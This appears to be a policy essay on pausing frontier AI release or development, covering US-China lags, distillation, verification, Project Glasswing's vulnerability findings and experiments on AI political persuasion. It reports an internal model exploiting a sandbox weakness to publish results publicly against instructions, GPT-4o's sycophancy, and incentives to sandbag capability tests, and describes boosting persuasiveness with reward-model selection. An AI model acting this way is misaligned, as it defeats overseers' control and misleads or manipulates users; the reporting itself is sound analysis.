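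Programmers could also switch legally to Claude, Google's Bard or the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which all remained available in Italy. Many may have done so within hours, so the small overall effect is weak evidence that programmers can manage without AI. It does suggest that blocking one product in one country changes little while close substitutes remain available. Losing a frontier model from 2026 would probably matter more to a programmer than losing ChatGPT did in 2023, at least if nothing similar were available.

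There is much less evidence on switching during the pauses of 2026. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, shortly before Anthropic announced its hold, so customers who wanted a newer model could switch to it. But Gemini 4 Neon would have attracted customers anyway, and a few days of usage figures could not show which of them switched because of the hold.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, are Chinese, but warns that this is misleading because most people who use Claude probably do so elsewhere. The figures show that some customers are willing to use Chinese models, but not that they switch to one when an American company pauses. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to cost US companies revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

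### How soon someone else offers the same capability

Holding back probably helps for the shortest time when only one US company does it. If leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, customers and attackers can soon get a similar model from another American company.

If all US developers held back, the nearest substitutes would mostly come from China, which ChinaTalk puts about six to seven months behind. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have also trailed the frontier by a roughly constant lag. Chinese and open-weight models overlap considerably, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

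Observers disagree about whether Chinese AI developers are closing the gap with American ones. Anthropic argued in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were catching up rapidly by training on American models' outputs without permission, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. The company was calling for tighter export controls at the time. Epoch AI thinks the gap has not changed much and is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, partly because export controls limit China's supply of chips. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has said it may be widening.

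A simple sum gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts when the leader slows its research:

months until the rival catches up = lead in months ÷ (rival's speed − leader's speed)

If the United States is 6.5 months ahead and stops while China continues at its usual pace, the lead lasts 6.5 months. If the United States slows to half its usual pace, the lead lasts 13 months. If that slowdown also reduces China to 80% of its usual pace, the lead lasts almost 22 months.

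If the leading developer slows down, its followers will probably slow down too, because they save work by copying it. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a similar argument for slowing US development. If American models and algorithms improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal.

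Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, is the kind of copying that depends most on release. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a competition mathematics test. Of the models trained on its answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent.

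Distillation may let a company use several times less computing power than it would otherwise need. But Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation makes up for a difference that large. Followers still need to run their own reinforcement learning to develop strong reasoning, as well as many of their own experiments.

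A deployment pause stops rivals from learning from new models' answers, while research inside the leading companies continues. ChinaTalk supposes that following closely gives Chinese laboratories about six months of progress. If US companies keep each new model private for an extra six months, those laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap between the two countries may stay the same or grow. A development pause is riskier for the leader, because its own progress slows as well. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or automated research to shrink the US lead without eliminating it.

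The gap between the models each country has on sale can differ from the gap between those in their laboratories. A US company may have a far better model in its laboratory while a Chinese rival sells the best one that customers can buy. The gap between publicly available models determines how long a deployment pause can prevent misuse, because withholding a model does little to prevent a cyberattack or persuasion campaign that someone could already carry out with a downloadable one.

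If ChinaTalk's estimates are right, withholding a new capability could keep it off the world market for roughly six months to a little over a year, provided every US company did so. The upper end is optimistic because it would require Chinese developers to lose nearly all their ways of following US developers, and withholding a product does not prevent theft or stop researchers from talking.

### Releases, secrecy and the pace of the race

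Competitors also learn from a release what is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners ran soon after the first runner did. Within months of OpenAI's release of o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories produced similar models. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

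A company that announces a model's abilities but withholds the model gives rivals the same encouragement as a release would, but they can't train their own models on its answers. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it warned software companies about the danger but also showed competitors that such a model was possible.

Complete secrecy might calm a race if rivals had no idea what they were missing, but it is hard to achieve because researchers gossip and change employers. Partial secrecy may be worse, because rivals can assume the worst about what they don't know.

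Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones. Many people in Washington still worry that China has a hidden advantage that tests do not capture. Qian traces some of this anxiety to the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which shocked many Americans. So a release can frighten rivals, as suspected hidden capabilities do, but they can at least test a released model and correct an exaggerated view of it.

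Amodei hopes that a leading company can also spread caution. In the second of his two essays on pacing, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the first doesn't make up for the second, because even the best current practices are inadequate.

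Recent events give some support to both views. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to give outside evaluators access. Within hours of Amodei's announcement on 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities. OpenAI's own delays earlier in the autumn followed misbehaviour by its agents, so they are weak evidence that one company's restraint persuades another. A public statement also costs a company much less than delaying a product.

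### What outsiders can check

A competitor is more likely to hold back if it can confirm that others are holding back too. How it could check depends on whether deployment or development is supposed to stop.

| Activity that should stop | What outsiders can see | How they could check | A likely way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Whether the model is on sale | Try to buy or download it | Sell a similar model as a minor upgrade |
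| Limited release | Little, if partners keep quiet | Inspect accounts and contracts | Describe ordinary customers as testers |
| Internal deployment | Almost nothing | Examine records of what staff and AI agents do | Describe capability research as safety work |
| Training | Perhaps the size and power use of a data centre | Examine what the chips are running | Disguise training as service to customers |

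Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) relies on embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company continuously with roughly an employee's access. They would report incidents, examine the training process as well as finished models, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

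Mowshowitz welcomes the idea but says that developers have not given evaluators all the access they promised. Even companies with no misconduct to hide have valuable trade secrets, and full access is expensive and inconvenient. He also suspects that an uncooperative company could manipulate written risk reports without much difficulty. An evaluator who can see only some of a company's work could confirm that one training run has not started, but might miss a similar run under another name.

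Compliance is even harder to check between countries. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while taking the difficulty of verification seriously, but neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read the code of its best laboratories. Chips are easier to count than experiments, and one of the bills Amodei supports would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. This would give the US government a better idea of how much training other countries could do.

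Even a deployment pause that both sides can verify does little to reassure a state that fears its rival's military or intelligence services, because those services could use a model that is never sold.

### Holding back alone or together

In the invented example, the block worked badly when a rival offered an equally capable model. If the rival must also hold back its new model, its 500 extra customers get an older one with a risk of 3, and total risk falls to 3,950, compared with 7,450 when only one company is blocked. Each company also loses fewer customers when both hold back, because customers have less reason to leave.

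Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The change has a reasonable defence, since a company with no lead gives up money and influence when it stops, while a rival quickly supplies the same capability. But if every developer adopted the same rule, two evenly matched companies would both carry on, even if each thought its model was dangerous. The rule would produce the least caution when the race was closest. It also depends on a company's estimate of its own lead, which could be wrong because competitors may have better models they have not released.

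In his September essay, Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. He wants government support because some useful agreements between competitors would be legally difficult. The idea has some support among employees of frontier companies. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counts 1,224 of their signatures on a letter asking for the ability to slow down, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Supporting that ability is easier than supporting a decision to slow down on a particular date.

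People who doubt that an American agreement would be enough usually point to China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead, because an authoritarian government could use powerful AI to repress people on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. He therefore combines slowing down at home with strict export controls meant to preserve that lead.

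Qian objects that nobody can say how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington who wanted to get further ahead before slowing down had no clear answer when she asked them. Some ways of extending the lead, such as using AI to build better AI, would also speed up the research that a pause is supposed to slow. A country could keep postponing its pause for as long as it felt threatened.

ChinaTalk and the AI Futures Project are more hopeful, and argue that the United States could begin on its own because Chinese developers would have less to copy. The AI Futures Project would then try to turn domestic rules into an international agreement. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. A refusal would mean that competition with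 China is not Amodei's main objection and that a treaty would not change his mind.

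## What the public gains and loses when release stops

A deployment pause would affect people outside the AI race even if every rival also paused. It would protect them from some misuse of the unreleased model, but they would go without its help and learn less about what AI can now do.

### Learning from use

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models gradually makes AI safer. *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by OpenAI, contrasts two views of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a person. In the first, AGI arrives suddenly, and developers can only practice for it by treating weaker systems more cautiously than seems necessary. OpenAI says this is why it held back GPT-2. In the second, AGI is one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems, and developers can learn how to make the next system safe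 by watching how people use the current one. OpenAI now expects AGI to arrive this way, and calls its practice of gradual release "iterative deployment".

In an earlier statement, OpenAI also argued that a gradual transition gives people, lawmakers and institutions time to try the systems for themselves, adapt the economy and write rules while mistakes still do fairly little harm.

Release can expose a fault that testing missed, as happened with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. After OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company went ahead because the usual tests had looked good and a small group of trial users had liked the update, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly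 off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It recognised the problem within two days and began restoring the old version the following Monday, which took about 24 hours.

This example only partly supports OpenAI's argument. Sycophancy was a common fault, so a test designed to find it would probably have found it. User feedback may also have helped cause it, since the update rewarded the model in part for the kind of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up.

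Rare faults are a better argument for release. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is:

chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, 10,000 test conversations have only about a 10 per cent chance of showing it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. If each had one conversation, about 5,000 people would encounter the fault in the first week. A limited release with 300,000 conversations would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it, and only about three people would encounter it. A limited release can therefore teach developers much of what a full release would, as long as the testers use the model as the public would and somebody recognises the fault.

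Developers can also learn from internal deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which the company gave to some of its staff. In one task, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and also published the results on a public website. OpenAI paused access, turned failures like this into new tests, added a monitor that reviews long sequences of actions, and restored limited access. The company counts the episode as a success for iterative deployment, but it learned these lessons without a general release. Although OpenAI quickly withdrew the published results, outsiders had already seen and copied them.

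The main objection to learning from release is that some harms are irreversible. Although a company can restore an old chatbot in a day, it cannot undo a cyberattack someone has carried out with the new one. OpenAI accepts that future risks may outweigh a model's benefits, and that it may then have to restrict the model to trusted users.

People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when a company decides whether to release a model. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the company's account favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history, and the staged release of GPT-2 supports him on this point, since it was much closer to iterative deployment than OpenAI's later account suggests.

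### What people can know about a model they cannot use

Amodei argues that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that slower progress would allow more time for public debate. A development pause helps that debate more than a deployment pause does, because people can catch up with the models that already exist. During a deployment pause, developers keep improving their models, so the public may be debating a system that is a generation or more out of date.

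A rough calculation shows how quickly the gap could grow. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles at a steady rate, and staff always have the newest model, then:

gap in task length = 2^(length of hold ÷ doubling time)

If the length of the tasks that AI models can handle doubles every four months, a 15-week hold on release would leave AI companies' employees with models that could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the public's models could. After a year, the tasks would be eight times as long.

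If companies stopped releasing new AI systems but kept developing them, voters and legislators who judge AI by the apps on their phones would underestimate both its benefits and its dangers. They might not realise that a company was using a far stronger system to design the next one. If that system worked against its makers' wishes, it could pass faults on to its successors. Even if it worked perfectly, it could give a few people in one company great power without anyone outside noticing. In 2025, hardly any rules specifically addressed this kind of internal use.

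A company can tell the public about a model without releasing it, and two such announcements have given legislators something to ask about. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers met to discuss Claude Mythos Preview after Anthropic announced it, even though no European government had access. In about May 2026, OpenAI announced that its long-running model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and two months later it described the model's failures.

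But the public cannot rely on an announcement until outsiders can check it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic's data looked "fishy" and that the company would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding software flaws, which was equally hard for his readers to check. Testers with access to a model can settle questions that a press release leaves open. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had access to Mythos Preview and, according to Anthropic, found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

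Embedded evaluators could tell the public more, because they would also see how a company trains its models and uses them internally. They would inform public debate best if, besides checking safety commitments, they published a few basic facts about the newest model:

- the date when staff began using it;
- its test results compared with those of the best model on sale;
- how much of the company's research it carries out;
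- any serious incidents.

The drawback is that rivals would read these facts too.

### Who gets the strongest tools

A deployment pause leaves the best models with their developers and anyone those developers choose. The first partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing included Amazon Web Services, Apple, CrowdStrike and Google. IT Brew's *CSA warns IT pros to prepare for ‘flood of vulnerabilities’* (2026) notes that this gave large technology companies a head start on their defences. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named, though Bank of America was also testing the model, according to Reuters. European banks had to wait longer. For several weeks, the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 organisations, so the government was also deciding who could use the model.

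The best defence of this inequality is that software companies need time to fix flaws before attackers get similar models. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to less careful developers. If the plan works, people benefit without using the model, because a fix to a web browser protects everyone who installs it.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, provides the clearest evidence that the plan can work. It repaired 423 security flaws in April 2026, up from a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). AI had found 271 of them, including 180 serious enough for an attacker to exploit if a user simply visited a malicious page. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found any of them, and its technology chief, Bobby Holley, called the remaining flaws "finite" (The Next Web's *Mozilla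 patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*). If he is right, defenders gain a lasting advantage by going first, because each old flaw they repair is one fewer for an attacker to find.

In the first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, a partner that runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

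Repairs to open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, have been much slower. The table compares the results.

| Software | Flaws reported to those who maintain it | Flaws repaired | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150, April 2026 | 271 found with AI | 271 | Mozilla's own engineers |
| Open-source projects, high and critical flaws, to 22 May | 530 | 75 | Mostly outside maintainers |
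| Open-source projects, all flaws, to 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | Mostly outside maintainers |
| Business customers' own code, three weeks to 22 May | Not published | More than 2,100 | The customers |

The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for tracking its reports. If maintainers made all 629 repairs in the seven months after Project Glasswing began, they averaged about 90 a month. At that pace, repairing the other 4,458 flaws would take about four years. The true pace may be faster, since some projects don't announce their repairs, but new reports also keep arriving.

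Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's public list of findings didn't match its dashboard. In September the dashboard showed 421 repairs and the list only 202. By November the list showed 217, although Anthropic had added 4,613 findings since September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Garrity also found that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. He works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, but his figures come from Anthropic's published records.

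Some of the burden has therefore shifted to the people the programme was meant to help. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and he had confirmed six as low severity. Other AI tools also add to this burden. Reports and enquiries to the encryption project OpenSSL rose from around nine a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source Software for the AI Era* (2026).

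It is hard to tell how many attacks the head start prevented. Garrity told Open Source Security (2026) that reported flaws rose sharply in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers exploited did not grow year over year. The restriction may have worked, since attackers did not have Mythos Preview. The danger may also have been exaggerated, as Garrity suspects, or attackers may already have had more known flaws than they could use.

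The last row of the table is evidence for wider access. The businesses in that row used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general release, and repaired more flaws in three weeks than open-source maintainers did in seven months. Anthropic explains that the businesses were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. More engineers may therefore help as much as a stronger model. IBM and Red Hat have promised $5 billion and 20,000 engineers for a project to find flaws and distribute tested repairs, and the US government launched the Gold Eagle programme in July to coordinate repairs.

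### Comparing the cost of delay with the time gained

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He still thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers spend it making models safer.

The cost of a pause depends on how much it really delays each benefit. Researchers can keep using older models, and new drugs still need clinical trials. A simple comparison is:

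cost of hold = benefit per month × months held × share of that time actually lost

gain from hold = lasting fall in the chance of disaster × harm from the disaster

In a hypothetical case, a company holds back a model for six months, and a treatment that will save 1,000 lives a month arrives three months late because researchers have to work with an older model. The delay leads to 3,000 deaths. If the hold is meant to protect against a disaster that would kill a million people, it is worthwhile only if it permanently lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. If the company gives medical researchers early access and the treatment arrives only two weeks late, the delay leads to about 500 deaths, and the hold has to lower the chance of disaster by only about 0.05 points to be worthwhile.

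The fall has to last because a hold that only postpones an attack is worth much less than one that prevents it. A pause that is long enough for one purpose can also be too short for another. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to repair on average. Red Hat's Gunnar Hellekson estimates in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) that large companies then need more than 40 days to install a critical repair. The two steps together take at least 54 days, so in a nine-week hold like the one on Mythos Preview, large companies would typically have repairs installed by the end only for flaws reported in the first nine days.

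Laws often take longer than nine weeks to pass, and workers may need years to train for a different occupation. A deployment pause therefore gives lawmakers and workers useful time only if it is long, and everyone else loses more from a long pause. Science and office work lose less in a short pause because most users have an adequate older model, but they lose more as the gap between that model and the new one grows.

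*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that as a pause gets longer, its benefits diminish and its costs grow. It also warns that temporary bans can become permanent. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every nuclear power plant. Some moratoriums do end, such as the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, which scientists soon lifted. The essay is about bans on developing AI, but a deployment pause could also last longer than planned if the law required companies to prove a model safe before releasing it, because nobody yet knows how to do that.

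People disagree about whose interests should count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once argued that reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point could justify delaying technology by more than 10 million years. If humanity could flourish for over a billion years, one per cent of that future is more than 10 million years. But the essay objects that his argument treats people alive today as replaceable and assumes that a long delay would not make the eventual civilisation less valuable. Anyone who gives more weight to living patients will accept far less delay. The disagreement matters far more for a hold of several decades than for one of a few weeks.

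A long pause could also leave society less prepared. Carlsmith warns that progress built up during a period of restraint could harm a civilisation that has not adapted to it. A developer can reduce this danger by releasing the withheld abilities in steps and describing each step in advance so that schools, employers and regulators can prepare.

### Between full release and none

Limited release is the most common compromise. A company can choose its users by profession, organization size or nationality. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, lets security professionals use its models for legitimate work without some of the usual safeguards. Adding users makes access fairer but also increases the chance that a malicious person gets hold of an account.

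A developer can also share a model's results while keeping the model private. OpenAI mentions this as a way to handle very dangerous systems, and Anthropic now offers something similar to open-source maintainers, who can ask for a scan of their software and receive the findings without gaining control of the model. A developer could run a withheld model for medical researchers in the same way. That would preserve some of the benefit, but the developer would decide which projects to help, and its staff would have less time for other work.

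A tax on deployment would ration use of a model by price. Under one proposal, weaker systems would be exempt, and a tax on more capable ones would slow job losses to a pace society could manage. The government could adjust the rate as it saw how employers responded. Unlike a deployment pause, the tax would let people whose work benefits most from the model keep using it, and the revenue could help displaced workers.

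A tax on AI may not protect jobs, because AI may be far cheaper than the people it replaces. Suppose a person does a task for $30. If AI can do it for $25, a 50 per cent tax raises the price to $37.50 and the employer keeps the worker. If AI can do it for $2, the same tax raises the price only to $3, and the tax would have to exceed 1,400 per cent to make the worker cheaper. A tax that high would also put AI out of reach of many small businesses and public hospitals.

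To tax deployment based on capability, the government would need a reliable way to measure capability, and developers would have a reason to make their models look weaker in tests. If the tax applied only to sales, a company could avoid it by using the model itself to compete with its former customers. Even a well-designed deployment tax would do little to prevent cyberattacks, because a criminal who expected to steal millions could afford to pay it.

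## How far AI persuasion changes minds

A deployment pause might also limit the use of AI for persuasion. The public benefit would depend on how much a conversation with AI changes what people think and do. Since 2024, researchers have tested this in experiments with more than 100,000 participants in total, most of whom were paid to take online surveys.

### What a five-point effect means

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Software then assigns each of them at random to one of two groups. One group chats with an AI that argues for the statement, while the control group chats about something unrelated to politics. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the groups:

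persuasion effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average before the conversations begin, and researchers use the first rating to correct for any remaining difference. Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the persuaded group rises to 47 while the control group rises to 42. The persuasion effect is five points, because the persuaded group would have risen two points anyway. Some research teams also question the same people weeks or months later to measure how much of the effect lasts.

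A five-point rise in the average rating does not mean five people in every hundred changed their vote. In each invented case below, the average rating of 100 people rises by five points, and people support a proposal if they rate it above 50.

| Ratings before the conversation | What the conversation changes | People who switch to supporting the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people at 20, 50 at 80 | Everyone rises by 5 | 0 |
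| 50 people at 20, 50 at 80 | Ten of the people at 20 rise by 50 | 10 |
| 40 people at 20, 20 at 48, 40 at 80 | Everyone rises by 5 | 20 |

The same average effect can therefore decide a close vote or change nothing, depending largely on how many people were already near the middle.

### From conspiracy theories to elections

Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments with almost 54,000 participants and found that older AI systems were about as good as human communicators at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour. According to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

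Conversations with newer chatbots gave more striking results. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that talking with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes a later study by Rand, Pennycook and others in which the AI's arguments still reduced belief in conspiracies when participants thought a human expert was writing them. This counts against the explanation that people defer to a machine because they think it knows more than they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) notes that a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy beliefs.

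Rand and Pennycook's group then tried to change people's views of candidates in real elections. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told it to be respectful and stick to facts. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

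The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Roughly one in ten Canadian and Polish participants had switched, Rand told AFP, as reported in The Star's *Studies* (2025). In the United States it was about one in 25, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Participants answered a few minutes after the conversation, and nobody checked how they eventually voted.

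The American effect was probably smaller because most people had already made up their minds about Trump and Harris. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, says a chatbot makes people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports a result that fits this explanation. Chatbots moved opinions by more than 10 points when they argued about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which few people would have had a lifelong loyalty.

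How large these effects are in practice depends on what else a campaign could do. Waldron puts the 3.9-point shift at roughly four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections, but that compares different people in different years. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI models with campaign videos directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They randomly assigned Americans to watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, chat with one of four AI models, or watch something unrelated. The campaign videos and chats were about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents.

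Chen and colleagues counted people who expressed any support, so their figures are people per hundred, not points on a scale. The video added 13.5 supporters per hundred viewers, and the chatbots added 20.3 per hundred users. An earlier experiment, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), compared a human advocate's video with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet among 5,198 people and found no significant difference. Newer models seem to be more persuasive than video. But a typical conversation lasted seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot, so it took far longer than the video. A campaign could show several advertisements in that time.

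Researchers also disagree about whether a conversation with an AI is more persuasive than a message written by one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive conversations were not clearly more persuasive than a generic AI-written message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with GPT-4o were 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and that the advantage with GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent. Conversation probably does help, since the second study found a similar advantage with two different models.

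### Contests with debaters and canvassers

In a 2026 paper, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of people who persuade professionally or in competitions. The team, based mainly at Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three of four experiments, each participant chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes about one of ten British policy proposals. Participants did not know whether the persuader was a person or a machine.

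The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard, as the best performers in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best and prepared for them in advance.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Persuasion effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
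|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 survey workers | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

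The AI models had an effect of about 13 to 14 points. No human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. Some of them might have changed sides without persuasion, so the gap between AI and people, 16.5 percentage points, is more informative than the 48 per cent.

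The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them which of their own conversations had worked and what the AI would have written at any point. They learned to make 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write about 55 words per reply and wait as long as a person would. Without these limits, it wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. With them, it also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned dropped by nearly 12 points, almost twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

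This suggests that the AI won mainly by supplying more material, and that it was not much better than a good debater at choosing what to say. Typed conversation adds to that advantage because people type much more slowly than they speak. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, so a canvasser could not use prepared answers. The human persuaders were strangers to the people they spoke with. A friend, a doctor or a local politician might do better, but the experiments did not test them.

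### How much comes from the model and how much from training it to persuade

If persuasive power comes mostly from the strongest models, only a few companies control it, but if it comes from extra training or a well-written prompt, other people can add it to models they already have. Hackenburg and colleagues designed a 2025 study, later published in *Science*, to separate these causes. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and what it knew about the participant.

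| Change | Gain in persuasion effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size, with different later training by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, in open-weight models | 2.3 |
| The same method in models that companies had already trained heavily | 0.6 |
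| Training open-weight models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3, which could be chance |
| A prompt to supply facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

To choose among replies, the researchers trained a "reward model" on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of an unmodified August 2024 version of the far larger GPT-4o.

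The study's figure for model size shows how much that gain was worth:

expected gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(ratio of computing power used in pretraining)

The researchers estimate that training GPT-4o took about 51 times as much computing power as training the small Llama model. The base-10 logarithm of 51 is about 1.7, so the formula predicts a difference of 2.7 points. The reward model therefore made the small model more persuasive by roughly as much as a fiftyfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

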